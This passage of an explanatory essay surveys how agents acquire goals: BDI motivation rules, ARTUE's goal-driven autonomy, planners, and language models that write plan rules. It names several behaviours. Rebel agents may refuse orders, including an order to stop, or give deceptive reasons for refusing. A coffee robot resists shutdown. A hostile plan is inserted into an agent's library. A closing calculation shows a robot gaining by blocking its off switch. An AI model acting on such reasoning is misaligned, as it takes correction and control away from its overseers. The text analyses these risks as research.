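2. The interpreter finds that the left side of the rule is true and checks that the robot is not already pursuing this goal at the top level.
3. It creates a new intention with the cleaning goal at its root.
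4. In a later cycle, the robot looks for a plan. Sardina and Padgham let an agent adopt such a goal only if its library holds a relevant plan, so a robot with no plan for cleaning would go no further.

The goal of cleaning the room arises while the program is running. Nobody asked the robot to clean that day, and it may have started with no goals. But the developer decided what would count as a reason to clean and as success, and when the robot should stop. The robot supplied only the belief that there was dirt. If its sensor mistakes a shadow for dirt, it acquires a top-level goal that its developer would not have wanted at that moment, even though the rule worked as written.

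A motivation rule also makes a goal harder to withdraw. If a caretaker deletes the cleaning goal while the room is dirty and the robot is idle, the rule will recreate the goal at the end of the next cycle. To prevent this, the caretaker has to change the rule or one of the beliefs that trigger it.

Such rules can replace maintenance goals, which makes it hard to say how many top-level goals an agent has. A developer could give the hospital robot a rule to adopt the goal of a full battery whenever its charge falls to 20%. Charging would then be a top-level goal, because the rule is not itself a goal and the new intention has no parent. If the developer had instead stored "keep the battery above 20%" as a goal, the robot would go to the dock at the same moments, but charging would be a sub-goal.

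### Goals formed in response to surprises

A motivation rule responds to a belief whether or not the agent expected it to become true. *Goal-driven autonomy* begins with a failed expectation. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced the idea together with a program called ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. ARTUE has a planner that works out a sequence of actions and the states they should produce. As Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, explain, the program then does four things while it carries out the plan:

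1. It compares what it observes with what the plan predicted, and notes any *discrepancy*.
2. It generates an explanation, which is a hypothesis about what caused the discrepancy.
3. It forms a goal that responds to the discrepancy, given the explanation.
4. It adds the goal to those already pending, changes or deletes others if necessary, and chooses which one to give to the planner next.

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. ARTUE controlled a Navy ship in three scenarios, which McKenney and Ruml (2023) summarise in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*.

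| Scenario | First goal | What happens | Further goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | identify nearby ships | a hidden submarine attacks | identify and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg | carry cargo between two points | lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises | take shelter; rescue people from a sinking ship |
| SubHunt | find and destroy a submarine | the submarine lays mines | sweep the mines |

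Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary. When they removed the goal reasoning, performance fell. In the Iceberg scenario, a ship that could only replan for its original goal might find a safer route for the cargo, but it would have no reason to stop for the people in the water.

The new goals still depend on the developers. ARTUE forms goals by applying *principles*, which are rules written by experts that specify which situations call for a goal and how important that goal is. For example, a principle might give the program the goal of seeking shelter when there are signs of a storm. Powell and colleagues note that ARTUE cannot respond to a situation for which nobody has written a principle. The program works out its own explanation of an unexpected event, but people chose the response. In this respect ARTUE's principles resemble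 the cleaning robot's rule, although ARTUE has a more elaborate way of arriving at the beliefs that trigger them.

#### Learning when to adopt a goal

Powell and colleagues built a second version, T-ARTUE, that learns this knowledge from an expert. Each time the expert names a goal, the program stores a case containing the state, the discrepancy, the explanation, the goal and its importance. When a new discrepancy occurs, it finds the most similar case and adopts that case's goal. If its confidence in the match is low, it prompts the expert for a goal or for confirmation of a general rule drawn from several cases. The expert can also criticise the program's choices after a run.

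A case holds between 40 and 70 facts, but usually only one to five matter, so the program can easily learn to rely on irrelevant ones. In one example, it chooses to shelter a ship partly because of a helicopter's position. The expert can correct this by marking the signs of a storm as the only relevant fact.

The experiments used an automated stand-in for the expert and trained T-ARTUE for 30 runs in each of two scenarios, repeating this ten times. T-ARTUE reached and kept 90% of ARTUE's performance after five runs of Sub Hunt and 15 of Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg. When the stand-in criticised fewer mistakes, learning took longer. With no criticism, performance sometimes collapsed because the program had made a wrong assumption early on that it could not correct by asking questions.

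T-ARTUE moves part of the choice of goals away from its developers, who no longer write the condition for each one. An expert gives only examples, and the program determines which other situations each example applies to. To find out which goals it will form, a developer has to examine the cases and the weights the program has given to their facts. The expert still names the goals, and the early collapse suggests that the method depends on someone continuing to monitor the program.

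#### Whether a planner is enough

McKenney and Ruml doubt that an agent needs a separate system for forming goals. They concede that ARTUE did worse without one, but compare this to taking the carburettor out of a petrol engine. That engine stops, but engines that use fuel injection or electricity don't need a carburettor. They propose instead an agent with a single goal, to keep costs as low as possible, and a planner that can cope with uncertainty.

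They built a small naval world on a grid of seven by seven squares, where a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three submarines. The ship can detect a submarine only within one square. Each move costs 1. A hit costs 10 if the Navy ship survives it and 40 if it does not, while the corresponding costs for a cargo ship are 20 and 80. The planner imagines $N$ possible worlds that fit what the ship has observed, and gives each available action $a$ the score

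$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c(s_i,a)+C_H(s_i')\big]$$

Here $c(s_i,a)$ is the immediate cost of the action in imagined world $s_i$, and $C_H(s_i')$ is the lowest cost the ship could achieve over the following $H$ steps. The ship takes the action with the lowest average cost. McKenney and Ruml used 30 imagined worlds and looked five steps ahead.

Across 200 random worlds, with three 30-step trials in each, this planner had lower costs than ships that stayed still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed rectangle or left their patrol to help a cargo ship under attack. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. The ship began to patrol although nobody had given it a goal or a rule for patrolling. In one run it believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the cost of moving, then changed its behaviour when submarines attacked two cargo ships at once.

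This shows that a planner can produce some of the behaviour for which Molineaux and colleagues built a goal-forming system. It doesn't show that the planner is better than ARTUE, because McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in their world. The two patrolling ships resemble the simpler programs that ARTUE had been tested against. The grid is also much easier to search than a simulator with continuous time and space.

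The result weakens the idea that a change of behaviour in the middle of a task reveals a new top-level goal. In the planner, protecting a particular cargo ship is only a means to a lower cost, and the top-level goal never changes. In ARTUE, the same switch would add a goal to the list. A designer who dislikes ARTUE's response to a storm can find and rewrite the principle behind it, but to change the planner's patrols, the designer has to adjust the costs and run the program again to see what it does.

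### Agents that refuse goals

In the cases so far, the agent adopted any goal a person gave it unless it had no way to pursue that goal. Aha and Coman (2017) propose *rebel agents*, which can object to or reject goals or courses of action that people or other programs assign to them. They argue that every member of a team, human or artificial, should protect safety, ethical behaviour and solidarity, and resist whatever undermines them. For example, a nurse might order the hospital robot to take a sample down a corridor without knowing that a patient has fallen there. The robot could refuse the route but still accept the delivery.

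Recent planners turn part of this idea into definite tests. *R-HTN* (2026) describes agents that plan by breaking tasks into smaller ones and that have built-in directives, such as keeping out of a red zone, alongside the goals that users give them. Let $\delta(s)$ be true if state $s$ violates a directive, and let $\pi_n$ be the next $n$ actions of the current plan. The agents can respond to three situations:

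- *Immediate:* $\delta(s)$ is true, so the agent is already in the red zone.
- *Projected:* $\delta(\pi_n(s))$ is true, so the plan will take the agent into the red zone.
- *Adaptive:* the agent repairs the plan to keep out of the red zone over its next $n$ actions and still reach the user's goal.

If the red zone were an isolation ward, an adaptive hospital robot would go around it and deliver the sample late. The nurse would get the delivery, but not by the requested route. If there were no detour, the robot would have to break either the directive or its commitment to the nurse.

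A refusal of this kind takes power from the user and leaves it with the designer, who wrote the directive. If the agent instead refuses on its own judgement about what is safe or ethical, the designer loses power too. That judgement may be wrong, so the agent could reject a good order, including an order to stop, and the people giving orders may have trouble telling a mistaken refusal from a justified one. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses "counternarrative intelligence", the ability to produce alternative accounts that support or justify a rebellion, and allows that an agent might use it sincerely or deceptively. A robot that gave a false reason for refusing would deprive the nurse of the information needed to overrule it.

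### When a goal is the agent's own

A robot seems more autonomous when it refuses an order or starts cleaning without being told. Researchers disagree about whether autonomy depends on what an agent does with its goals or on where the goals came from.

#### Several goals and a choice between them

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) held that an agent is autonomous if it has several top-level goals, some of which it has to maintain over time, and is free to choose between them. They said it does not matter whether the goals came from inside the agent or from someone else. The hospital robot, with a delivery to make and a battery to keep charged, could qualify.

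Ignoring where goals come from has some merit, since people take on many goals because an employer or a friend asks them to, and may still use their own judgement about which to put first. But Huber objects that an agent could count as autonomous on this definition even if an outside force completely dominated its goals. The agent's freedom to choose among its goals may not answer this objection. If the developer has given each of the robot's goals a number for its importance, and the robot always picks the goal with the highest number, the developer has made the choice as well.

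Having more goals can also make a program less of an agent. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more agentive partly by having better ways to keep their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. A robot with two top-level goals, delivering and patrolling, would achieve neither if it kept abandoning each task for the other.

#### Motivations

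Luck and d'Inverno (1995) traced an agent's goals to its motivations, which in their framework do not derive from anything else. They defined a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and an autonomous agent as anything that has motivations. Unlike Covrigaru and Lindsay's definition, theirs distinguishes a robot that can only carry out requests from one that generates its own goals.

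The framework does not require a motivation to originate in the agent. The cleaning robot appears to pass the test because of a single line in its motivation library, and its developer could reverse the motivation by editing that line. Huber raises the same objection to Luck and d'Inverno as to Covrigaru and Lindsay. Calling motivations underived describes their position at the top of the program but leaves out the person who put them there.

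#### Distance from outside influence

Huber proposes measuring autonomy as separation from outside influences. He builds on Cristiano Castelfranchi, who required an agent to reason about outside information and pass it through its beliefs before changing its goals. For a given part of the agent, Huber counts the fewest layers of reasoning and representation that an influence must pass through to reach it. Zero means that outsiders can write directly into that part, and infinity means that they cannot affect it at all, which Huber thinks would probably indicate a "completely sociopathic agent".

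He works this out separately for beliefs, goals, intentions and plans. A JAM agent can acquire a goal through an ordinary plan, through a plan that chooses among other plans, or through the Observer. The first two routes have three layers and the last has one, so the score for goals is

$$\lambda_\Gamma=\min(3,3,1)=1$$

Its intentions score 3 because the agent must list the applicable plans before anything can select one. Disabling the Observer would raise the score for goals to 3, but the agent usually cannot go long without the work the Observer does.

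The separate scores are useful because an outsider may be able to control an agent without changing its goals. Huber considers a hostile plan that someone has added to the agent's plan library. The agent will run the plan only if it fits a goal or belief the agent comes to have, but once running, the plan can make the agent do anything. The hospital robot could keep its goal of delivering samples while a stranger's plan for "deliver sample" made it carry them out of the building.

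However, the count has two weaknesses as a measure of autonomy. It treats a layer that accepts every goal the same as one that examines each goal carefully, and Huber admits that adding layers just to raise the number would at some point bring no real benefit. More seriously, he counts the files an agent reads at start-up as internal. A robot that took all its goals from its developer's file and had no way to receive others would therefore score infinity, even though its developer had chosen every goal. The measure captures only how independent an agent is of others while it runs.

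#### Purposes of one's own

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of a journal article from November, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that AI agents and living things both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but of fundamentally different kinds. In his view, current AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, while organisms have their own purposes, which arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour. He does not think having one's own purposes requires biological material. AI systems could come to have them, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already, but he thinks people could also choose to keep developing AI systems as tools.

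Tom Cochrane, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but holds that these mean nothing apart from the aims people set. Running past a defender is a sub-goal only for someone who is trying to score. In his view, living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity grows out of the processes that continually rebuild their bodies and keep them alive. The hospital robot also keeps itself running by going to the charging dock, but it does so because of a line in its program, and charging does not rebuild any part of it.

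Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Chai and Railton (2026) define agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and say that AI development increasingly draws on systems with some degree of it. A system can have that capacity whatever the source of its goals, whereas Cochrane thinks it misleading to call something an agent unless its goals are independent of people. Chai and Railton could still agree with Cochrane on most of the facts. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that prompts, preset objectives and reward functions still drive most of what AI systems do, and that their ability to form goals remains largely domain-specific. That fits Shea's view of the present, though evidence that most systems don't generate their own goals doesn't show that none do.

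The hardest case for Shea is a system that pursues a goal nobody wanted. He maintains that even AI systems with non-aligned goals lack purposes of their own. But if no person chose the goal, "externally imposed" cannot mean "set by a person". It could mean that a training process produced the goal, but animals also got their goals from a process they did not choose, evolution. Shea's answer has to rest on how purposes and behaviour develop together in living things, and a critic can ask why a machine's training and later activity could not be linked in the same way.

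Even if Shea is right, his distinction does not settle how much control a designer has. The hospital robot opens the laboratory door at night because it never dropped a sub-goal from a cancelled delivery. The robot has no purpose of its own in Shea's sense, and on Cochrane's view its sub-goal has lost its meaning, but it still opens a door that the developer did not want open.

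## Sub-goals proposed by planners and language models

If the laboratory rejects the hospital robot's badge and someone has locked the hatch, the robot has no rule left to try and the delivery fails, even if the key to the hatch is hanging at the porters' desk. The robot can drive to the desk and pick up a key, but no developer has written a rule that combines these steps to deliver a sample.

A planner or a language model can work out the missing steps while the robot is running. That makes the robot more resourceful, but its developer can no longer list in advance the sub-goals it might adopt.

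### Planning from first principles

In planning from first principles, the developer describes what each action requires and what it changes, and a search program called a *planner* combines the actions. Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, use a standard form of description. A state $S$ is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action $a$ has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. The robot can perform $a$ if $S$ contains all the preconditions, and the new state is

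$$S' = \big(S \cup \text{add}(a)\big) \setminus \text{del}(a)$$

Given the current state and a goal, the planner looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal is true. Suppose the developer has described four of the robot's actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive from *x* to *y* | robot at *x* | robot at *y* | robot at *x* |
| take key | robot at desk, key at desk | robot has key | key at desk |
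| unlock hatch | robot at hatch, robot has key | hatch unlocked | nothing |
| pass sample through | robot at hatch, hatch unlocked, robot has sample | sample in laboratory | robot has sample |

The robot is at the laboratory door with the sample, and the hatch is locked. The robot can get the sample into the laboratory only by passing it through the unlocked hatch. To unlock the hatch, it needs the key, which is at the desk. The planner therefore finds a plan with five steps: drive to the desk, take the key, drive to the hatch, unlock it and pass the sample through.

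The planner has now derived two sub-goals from the preconditions, getting the key and unlocking the hatch. The developer may have described the action of taking a key only so that the robot could bring keys to nurses. The descriptions also omit the reason the hatch is locked, which may be that nobody is inside to receive samples. A developer who wants to keep the robot from taking the key has to remove the action, add a precondition such as a porter's permission, or give the action a high cost so that the planner chooses another plan if there is one.

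Developers of early BDI systems used stored rules because planning took too much computation. Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that better algorithms have gradually removed this obstacle. A developer can also generate plans before the agent starts. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes a tool that turns a goal, written as a logical formula, into plan rules for AgentSpeak. The logic can express what an agent is able to achieve when other agents may help or hinder it. The developer can inspect the rules before the agent uses them.

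### A planner in place of the library

Many BDI agents that can plan still have a plan library as well. Meneguzzi and colleagues built an agent, GePetto, that has none. Its designer writes the action descriptions and a list of desires, each with a condition that says when it is relevant. Whenever GePetto has no intentions left, it chooses new ones in four steps:

1. It selects the desires whose conditions are true and whose goals it has not yet reached.
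2. It removes any that it can show to be impossible.
3. It searches for one *generalised plan* that works for some or all of the remaining desires.
4. It adopts those desires as intentions and attaches the shared plan to each.

A generalised plan is a small program with loops and conditional jumps. For example, a program that collects, packs and delivers each package can handle any number of packages. When GePetto works on an intention, it runs the program against its current beliefs to produce an ordinary sequence of actions. If an action fails, GePetto tries to get a new sequence from the same program, and drops the intention if it can't. The desire can become an intention again if the planner finds a different program.

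The planner therefore affects both which goals GePetto pursues and how it pursues them. If a hospital robot worked this way, ten routine deliveries might share a plan while an urgent one needed another. The designer can attach priorities to desires, but the published filter accepts any set of desires that share a plan, so the urgent delivery might have to wait.

Meneguzzi and colleagues present the shared plan as a way of screening intentions for compatibility, which Bratman's theory requires and most BDI platforms leave to the programmer. But the test only checks that the program would achieve each desire on its own, starting from the present state, so it can accept desires that the agent cannot achieve together. For example, one program could take a trolley to ward A or to ward B, but the trolley cannot end up in both.

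A test compared GePetto with an otherwise similar agent that made a separate plan for each desire. The agents had between 5 and 25 desires to pack packages and take them to the right places in a simulated warehouse with 15 locations, where no action failed. GePetto called its planner once, while the other agent called its planner once for every desire and spent far longer planning.

The second test, in a simulated factory, was harder. Each block needed work from three of ten machines, and at every step there was a 20% chance that a machine would break down for six steps. Finding a generalised plan from scratch took orders of magnitude longer than making ordinary plans one by one. Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore ran the planner in advance to produce a *plan sketch*, a partly finished program that GePetto could repair as it went. With the sketch, GePetto again made fewer calls and spent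 much less time reasoning. However, the comparison does not count the time spent preparing the sketch, and the other agent had nothing prepared in advance.

A sketch requires some of the work of writing a plan library, but it also gives designers back some of the control. They can write the sketch by hand, specifying the steps they care about and leaving the planner to fill in the rest.

### Learned components inside BDI agents

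Developers can also put a trained model inside a BDI agent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a survey from October 2025, reports that dozens of new frameworks appear each year and sorts them by whether the model is used for the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions.

A designer's control over an agent's sub-goals depends on what a trained model supplies. A model that recognises shut doors in camera images supplies only beliefs. Its errors may trigger the wrong rule, but the designer still wrote every available sub-goal. A model that writes rules, by contrast, can add sub-goals that nobody listed.

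BDI agents can use language models in several ways. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) suggests using them to turn an ambiguous order into concrete goals and to break large tasks into sub-goals, though it warns that they may respond too slowly for some real-time uses. It also describes NatBDI, whose developers write the plan library in a restricted form of ordinary language. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the language model in NatBDI only judges whether a rule's condition fits the agent's beliefs, so it can cause the agent to use the wrong rule but cannot write a new one.

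In ChatBDI (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025), a language model translates between the ordinary sentences people use and KQML, a message format for agents. Developers can therefore add conversation to an existing Jason agent without changing its source code. One type of KQML message is a request to achieve a goal, so a bad translation could give the agent a top-level goal that the speaker never intended, though all its plans would still come from the developer.

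A language model can also write the formal description that another program reasons about. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on this task. On controlled games, 134 of their 135 descriptions passed a check that they would run. On open-ended situations, 104 of 135 passed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on all 27 of theirs, and the other three models passed on 16 or 17 each. A description that runs can still differ from the expert-written reference. Each model described each of nine games three times, and all three descriptions matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and game. Some mismatches may be harmless, because a situation can have several reasonable descriptions. The models added structure more often than they left it out. If a model added an unnecessary precondition to a description of a robot's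 actions, it would give the planner an unnecessary sub-goal.

### A language model that writes plan rules

Ciatto and colleagues used JaKtA, a programming framework based on AgentSpeak, to build a BDI agent that gets plan rules from a language model when none of its own apply. The agent sends the model its goal, its current beliefs, and the goals, beliefs and actions it already has. The model returns one or more rules, which the agent adds to its plan library.

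The design lets the model invent new goals and beliefs but not new actions. In their running example, an agent on a grid has to reach an object called home and has no plan for doing so. A good answer would contain three rules:

- If home is here, do nothing.
- If home is in a neighbouring square, move there.
- If home is not in sight, pick a random free direction, move that way and try again.

Picking a random free direction is a new sub-goal. The agent has no rule for it, so it queries the model again and receives a rule that selects any direction without an obstacle. In this way the agent can build a hierarchy of sub-goals, most of which were not in the original program.

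The language model proposes the sub-goals, and the BDI interpreter accepts them and carries them out. The interpreter can use a generated rule whenever the rule's condition is true, just as if a developer had written it. It does not check whether the sub-goal is sensible. Ciatto and colleagues leave methods for validating the generated rules to future work.

They ran the agent five times with each of four models:

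| Model | Runs that reached home | Rules per run | New goals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Five runs are too few to rank the models, all of which have newer successors. GPT-4.1 reached home in every run, but about once per run it used an existing goal in a way that did not fit the developer's description. Success at a task therefore does not show that the new rules use the agent's goals as the developer intended.

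Developers of such an agent write fewer rules but more explanations. Ciatto and colleagues let developers attach a sentence to each goal, belief and action, such as "an obstacle is perceived in direction Dir". The language model relies on these sentences, so a carelessly worded one can lead to a bad rule. Developers limit the agent most firmly through its set of actions, because a rule cannot make the agent do something it has no code for.

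Suppose the hospital robot used this method when the laboratory rejected its badge. A language model might return the rule "if the badge fails, find a member of staff and ask them to open the door". Finding a member of staff would be a new sub-goal, and the robot would drop it if it abandoned the delivery, like any other sub-goal on the stack. But the rule would stay in the library, so the robot might interrupt staff on later deliveries too.

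Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, define a common vocabulary for describing an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. They designed it to answer 18 questions, including which goal an intention serves, which process produced it and when it was in force. An engineer who recorded these answers could separate the sub-goals a developer wrote from those a language model added.

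### Agents built directly on a language model

In the hybrids above, a conventional program stores the goal and controls execution. Many newer agents give both jobs to the language model. In ReAct, a common design, the model writes a step of reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The model can propose a sub-goal and act on it without a separate component that accepts or rejects it.

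The top-level goal of such an agent depends on its training, its standing instructions and the user's request, and is not stored as a field in a program. Suppose a hospital builds its robot this way. Training has inclined the model to help users and avoid harm. In the *system prompt*, a standing instruction to the model, the hospital tells it to deliver samples promptly and stay out of isolation rooms. A nurse then asks it to take a sample to the laboratory. An engineer can read the prompt and the request, but cannot tell from them how the model will weigh speed against staying out of isolation rooms.

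The agent's intentions may not be stored anywhere either. The model may write out a plan, but that text only influences its later output, and the model does not have to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls a mismatch between the declared plan and the agent's actions a "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap", and notes that most evaluations check only whether the agent completed its task. A reader may therefore learn less about what the robot will do from its plan than they would learn about a BDI agent from its intention stack.

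Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, checked whether LLM-based agents plan, monitor and give up as a BDI agent should. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as stacking blocks or assigning hospital patients to suitable beds, and made ten of them impossible. A formal model that the agents could not see determined whether each action was allowed. The agents either wrote a complete plan in advance or worked step by step, using tools to inspect and change the situation. When they worked step by step, an action that was not allowed ended the attempt.

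| Measure | Planning in advance | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the 40 possible tasks | 77.5% | 40% |
| Attempts at impossible tasks in which the system recognised the problem | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

An agent acting step by step could have written a full plan and then carried it out, so the environment does not explain why it did worse. The agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare them to the bold agents of Kinny and Georgeff's Tileworld experiments, which finished their plans without stopping to reconsider. They also note that a rational agent should drop a goal it believes to be impossible, as in Cohen and Levesque's theory, but these agents hardly ever did.

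In one version, a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action. It had the same history as the first copy and could not inspect the state independently. Forbidden actions still ended 66% of attempts at tasks that could be completed, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and many more attempts ran out of time.

The tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. Models trained for long reasoning were deliberately left out, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. They do show that the tested agents differ in design from a single-minded BDI agent, which has a rule for giving up on impossible goals. The tested agents gave up only if the model happened to recognise the problem.

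### Inferring intentions from behaviour

If an agent does not store its intentions, an engineer has to infer them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that does not depend on how the agent works inside. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action if another action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

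In one example of sub-goals, a robot has to fetch coffee. It gets the beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. The robot could skip any of these steps if the step's result were guaranteed. It therefore intends all three results, even if no line of its program lists them as goals.

The definition also applies to a dental patient who expects a filling to hurt. The patient intends the repair, because they could stay at home if the tooth were certain to be repaired anyway. They do not intend the pain, because staying at home would be no better than before if only the pain were certain. Unlike Cohen and Levesque's account, the definition gives the right answer even for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt.

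The full version compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ another policy it could have followed and $U$ its utility. For $\pi$ to intentionally cause a set of outcomes $Y$, there must be some $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side of the inequality is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the other policy if, in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ were fixed at the values that $\pi$ would have produced. No smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the inequality. This last condition excludes side effects but allows the agent to have several reasons at once. For example, a donor may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, even if none of these reasons would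 have been enough alone.

Nobody can read these expectations directly from a language model, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent always chooses the best policy, however its surroundings change, and switches policy only for a strictly better result.

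They first apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers placed the coin directly in front of the trained program, it still ran to the end. Guaranteeing that the program would get the coin did not change its behaviour, so the coin alone was not the reason for that behaviour, although the trainers had wanted the program to collect it.

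Researchers tested GPT-4's intentions by changing its prompt. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it gave advice on taking aspirin instead. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another case, the system prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards saying "monkey", which had become a sub-goal.

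A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, so the test implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful.

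The difficulty is probably common with language models, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model other information. An engineer would need to try several wordings before trusting the result. The examples are individual conversations, so they show how the test works but not how reliable it is. They still give some reason to doubt Gatti and colleagues' claim that language models lack intentionality, because GPT-4 first pursued "monkey" as a means to "banana", even though it had no store of intentions.

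### Commitment and checks around the model

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, a book chapter from December 2025, also proposes that a language model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but that the surrounding software must "adopt, commit, monitor, and revise" them by explicit rules. In this design, an intention is a kind of contract that states what must be true before the agent starts, while it works and when it has finished.

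The chapter illustrates this with an agent that looks after electric vehicles. When a vehicle reports that its battery is too hot, a goal manager creates the task of diagnosing the fault. A language model suggests that fast charging in hot weather may be the cause, and proposes collecting more temperature data, running a simulation and, if the risk is high, reducing the vehicle's power. A verifier compares the proposal with known faults and company policy. Another component checks the details of each tool call and runs the simulation, and a supervisor authorises the reduction in power only if the predicted risk exceeds a set limit. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person.

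This design has no test results, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' experiment supports part of it. Their reviewer, which had no information beyond what the acting model had, did not help. They recommend a validator that checks each action against a formal description of the task and blocks those that violate it before they happen. It is not known whether the agents would recover after being blocked. Like a planner, the validator can account only for restrictions that someone has written into the description.

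The software has to check each action as well as approve the plan, because a model's actions may differ from the plan it produced.

### Older work under newer names

Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that much of what companies sell as "agentic AI" is what researchers have long called intelligent agents. By the mid-1990s, researchers had defined an agent as a system that acts autonomously and flexibly in its environment to meet its design objectives. They later developed standards for communication between agents and methods for negotiating and deciding whom to trust. Botti welcomes agents based on language models but wants their developers to use this work instead of repeating it.

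*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* partly supports this view. It compares ten older architectures, including BDI, with eight general frameworks for language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. Modern developers have rebuilt many of the older mechanisms for memory, failure recovery and skill use, often without any sign that they took them from earlier work. But the review found no system that combined lasting intentions, reconsideration and the ability to change methods during a task. Its classifications are provisional because a second researcher had not yet checked them.

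The complaint about repetition can be taken too far. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* acknowledges that language models bring a range of abilities that hand-written reasoning never had, along with new kinds of uncertainty about each step. The October 2025 survey warns of a different problem, "eliminativism", which is the tendency to treat beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary once a trained model performs well without them. An agent may be able to perform a task without a separate record of its goals, but when a nurse cancels a delivery, the hospital still needs a way to find everything the robot was doing for that delivery.

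## Whether fixed top-level goals keep sub-goals harmless

Some of the hospital robot's actions during a delivery may be harmful even if an engineer can list them all and trace each one to a goal that a person gave it. The robot might unplug an infusion pump, or keep a nurse away from its off switch, to complete an ordinary delivery.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable AI systems would often adopt the same sub-goals even if their top-level goals were very different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument, called the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine can deliver more samples, prove more theorems or sell more shoes if it stays switched on and has more money and energy. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists self-preservation, goal preservation and securing resources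 as the usual examples of such sub-goals. If the thesis is true, a designer cannot avoid these sub-goals by picking a harmless top-level goal, because almost any goal would lead to them.

### A calculation about the off switch

Suppose the robot completes 90% of its deliveries if people can switch it off and 99% if they cannot. If a completed delivery is worth 1 and a failed one 0, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.90 and blocking it 0.99. An agent that compares every available means and chooses the one with the highest expected value will block the switch.

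The robot does not have to dislike being off. If $p$ is the chance that someone presses the switch during a delivery, then

$$0.99\,(1-p)=0.90,\qquad p=\tfrac{1}{11}$$

People stop about one delivery in 11, and a robot that blocks the switch completes nearly all of those deliveries. For any other task that needs a running robot, with the same odds and a value of $V$, blocking the switch gains $0.99\times\tfrac{1}{11}\times V=0.09V$. The gain is positive whether the task is delivering, patrolling or cleaning.

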